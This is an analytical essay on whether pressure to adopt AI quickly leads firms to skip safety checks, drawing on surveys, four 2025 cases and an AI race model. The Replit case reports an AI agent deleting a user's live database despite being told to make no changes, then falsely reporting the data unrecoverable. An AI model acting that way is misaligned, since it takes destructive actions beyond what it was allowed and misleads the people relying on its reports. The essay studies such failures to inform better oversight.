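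Most firms may lose very little from a cyber breach. In the British official survey, the typical business put the cost of its most disruptive breach at £0, and 95% put it at £4,000 or less. The average in IBM's study is $4.99 million, but that study selects organisations that lost data, while the British survey includes many tiny firms and minor attacks, mostly fraudulent emails. Neither figure is specific to AI. Still, a small business that skips an expensive check may be making a reasonable decision if its worst likely loss is a few thousand pounds.

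The rising number of AI incidents also does not establish whether firms that hurry skip checks. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, recorded 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Some of these involve criminals using AI for fraud, so no deployer failed to check anything. More firms were also using AI, so the count could have risen even if the risk for each firm stayed the same.

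### Four failures

Individual cases can show more precisely which check was missing. The four below all became public in 2025.

Deloitte's Australian firm wrote a report for the federal employment department under a contract worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used generative AI, and repaid the last instalment of its fee. Someone could have caught the errors by looking up the references, probably in a day or two. Public accounts of the case do not attribute the errors to a deadline.

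McDonald's restaurants used a chatbot from Paradox.ai to screen job applicants. Security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry logged in to the system with "123456" as both username and password. A second flaw gave them access to a database of up to 64 million application records. Paradox.ai said that the login belonged to a test account unused since 2019, and that the researchers had viewed the personal details of only five applicants. An independent security test would very likely have found the password. The rush to adopt generative AI can't have been the original cause, because Paradox.ai should have closed the account years before.

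Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit when the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. He had told it to make no further changes. The agent reported that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin was able to restore it. Replit apologised and said it would keep test databases separate from live ones. The missing check was a limit on what the agent could do, since an instruction alone could not stop it. Lemkin was trying out the tool, and there is no sign that a competitor was pushing him to go faster.

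Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system to answer calls. The Finance Sector Union disputed the cuts and said call volumes were rising. Within weeks the bank reversed its decision, apologised, and admitted it had not adequately considered all the relevant business factors. It could have avoided this by rolling the system out in stages and keeping the staff until calls had actually fallen. The bank announced the cuts before it had good evidence that the system worked, which looks like haste, but it did not say it felt rushed.

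In all four cases it is clear which check was missing. Time pressure is not documented in any of them, and it doesn't explain the McDonald's case well. The known harm was fairly small (part of a fee, some embarrassment and a few days of repair), although a criminal who had found the McDonald's password first could have done far more damage. Three of the missing checks would have taken little effort, which suggests that people didn't think of them rather than that they ran out of time. Hurry may make people less likely to think of such checks, but the public record can't show that.

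Cases like these also can't show how risky it is to skip a check, because journalists cover the firm whose report contained invented references but not the firms that didn't check their references and happened to have no errors.

### Would rivals trade caution for speed?

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition reduces safety. It covers teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, not firms that buy it. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of caution, s, from 0 to 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

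A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that the leading team has a capability of 0.8, its closest rival has 0.6, both know this, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a caution of 0.6, its score would be 0.2. The rival could beat that with a caution of just under 0.4, which would be worth almost 0.4 to it. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the rival would overtake. The leader therefore has to be less cautious. At 0.4, its score is 0.4, and the rival would have to cut its own caution below 0.2 to win. That is worth less than 0.2, which is what the rival gets by letting the leader win (0.4 × 0.5), so it has no reason to overtake. In general, the leader's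 caution is:

s = (leader's capability − rival's capability) ÷ e

If this comes to more than 1, the leader can be fully cautious. In the example it is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%, although the leader could have been fully cautious without a rival. A smaller lead or greater enmity would raise that chance. Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that the danger also increases when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

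The model fits deployers poorly. It has one winner, but thousands of insurers can use the same claims agent, and the first to adopt it does not stop the others. A disaster in the model hurts every team equally, whereas an insurer that wrongly refuses claims hurts its own customers and itself, and may help its rivals. Firms that are harmed by their own failures have a reason to be careful that does not depend on what competitors do.

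But a deployer rarely bears the full cost of its errors. When a customer never challenges a wrong refusal, the customer bears the loss instead of the insurer. For the insurer in the earlier example, expanding the test from 300 cases to 3,000 costs $95,000, including the cost of the five-week delay. Suppose the larger test would prevent 48 serious errors that would each do $3,000 of harm, for a total of $144,000.

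| Situation | Harm the insurer would pay for | Cost of the larger test, as the insurer sees it | Does it run the test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pays for all the harm | $144,000 | $95,000 | Yes |
| Half the customers never complain | $72,000 | $95,000 | No |
| It pays for all the harm, but fears losing $60,000 of business by waiting | $144,000 | $155,000 | No |

In the second row, the insurer skips a worthwhile test even though it has no competitors to worry about. Better complaint procedures or stricter liability would fix this, but telling the insurer not to hurry would not. In the third row, the insurer skips the test only because it expects the delay to lose it customers. If those customers would have stayed, skipping the test harms its customers and leaves the insurer $49,000 worse off.

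The evidence on early adopters matters for safety because a firm that wrongly believes late adopters never catch up will overestimate what it loses with each week of testing. The more it overestimates that loss, the more checks will seem not worth the delay, even if the firm would pay for all of its own mistakes.

A firm's failures might also spread beyond its customers. Kikuchi warns that banks using the same AI models could make the same mistake at the same time and so endanger the financial system. No single bank has much reason to spend money preventing that. But the evidence for this warning is thin, because Kikuchi measured how banks' returns moved with adoption at similar banks, not how AI systems failed.

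### Other reasons for weak checking

Lack of skill is the best-supported explanation. Knowledge gaps topped the list of obstacles, and larger firms, which can afford specialists, check more. In the British survey, 48% of large businesses reviewed the security risks posed by their immediate suppliers, compared with 12% of businesses with fewer than ten staff and 15% of businesses overall. The question covered suppliers of every kind, so hurry to adopt AI is unlikely to explain why so few firms check.

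Hurry and lack of skill are hard to separate completely, though. A firm without the right staff could hire them or wait until it had trained some. If it goes ahead anyway because it is afraid of falling behind, it may cite a lack of knowledge in a survey even though hurry also played a part.

Vendors can make checking difficult by disclosing little about how their systems work. That is a reasonable excuse for not examining the model itself, but a firm can still test the system on its own cases and limit what the system can access. Weak liability may matter more. Most laws written for deployers have yet to take effect, so a firm that skips a check often faces no penalty unless something goes wrong. Firms might also choose cheap models and accept lower quality. Open-source and vendor AI have similar incident rates, which is mild evidence that this choice is not the main security problem, but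 those rates don't measure mistakes in ordinary work.

Staff also bypass every check by using AI that the firm never approved, often called shadow AI. In the IBM study, 43% of breached organisations had a security incident involving shadow AI, up from 20% a year earlier, and these breaches cost an average of $5.39 million. In EY's 2026 poll, 45% of technology executives reported that employees' use of unauthorised AI tools had caused a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the past year. The executives also said that 52% of AI projects run by individual departments had no formal approval or oversight.

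Moving slowly may lead more staff to use unapproved AI. Reed (2026), in *Steve Hasker Warns Ai Impact On The Consulting Industry Deepens Shadow AI*, reports a Thomson Reuters survey of professionals such as lawyers and accountants. A third used unapproved AI, and the share rose to 41% among those who thought their organisation was too slow to adopt AI. Reed notes that the number of people surveyed is unclear, and those who complain about slowness may be enthusiasts who would use their own tools anyway. But if a firm bans AI for a year while it completes its checks, its staff could plausibly paste client documents into a public chatbot in the meantime. A firm can reduce this risk by quickly approving one low-risk tool and taking longer over agents that can make payments.

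### Firms that move early and still check

In Australia, early adopters of AI have stronger controls than firms that started recently, which suggests that adopting early did not mean adopting carelessly. Organisations that had used AI for at least four years scored 54 out of 100 on Fifth Quadrant's index, and newer users scored 42. Larger organisations tend to have started earlier, but size can't explain the whole gap, because the largest organisations scored only seven points more than the smallest.

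The comparison shows that starting early doesn't leave a firm with permanently weak controls, but it doesn't show how careful the early adopters were when they began. They have had years to add controls, perhaps after mistakes, and organisations that failed badly with AI may have stopped using it and dropped out of the survey. The score also rises with the number of practices an organisation reports or plans, and organisations with more AI systems have more reason to adopt those practices.

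Industry comparisons show a similar pattern. In McKinsey's survey, the highest scores for responsible AI were in financial services and in technology, media and telecommunications. Heavy regulation may explain the score for financial services, but technology companies have adopted AI faster than most, and 85% of the technology executives in EY's poll said they put speed first. Half of the executives in that poll said their AI governance leaders could independently halt an important project that failed safety or ethical standards, and another 42% said that halting one required the board or chief executive.

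Many firms also hold AI back over worries about it. In the survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 62% named security and risk concerns as a barrier to using AI agents at full scale, far more than named any other obstacle. In Grant Thornton's survey, 95% of organisations did not let agents make high-stakes decisions without human review. Firms may overstate how thorough that review is, but these answers do not suggest that most are handing their riskiest decisions to untested systems.

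Some surveys report that firms with stronger controls gain more from AI. EY found in 2025 that organisations that monitored AI in real time were 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth and 65% more likely to report improved cost savings. McKinsey found that organisations investing at least $25 million in responsible AI were far more likely to attribute more than 5% of their operating profit to AI. But 41% of organisations with revenue of at least $30 billion expected to spend that much, while very few small ones could afford to, so McKinsey may largely be comparing giant companies with the rest. EY and McKinsey also sell advice on responsible AI.

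In those results, firms with good controls do not appear to be doing worse, which counts against the belief that a firm must give up its controls to profit from AI. The results are too weak to show that checks recover their cost.
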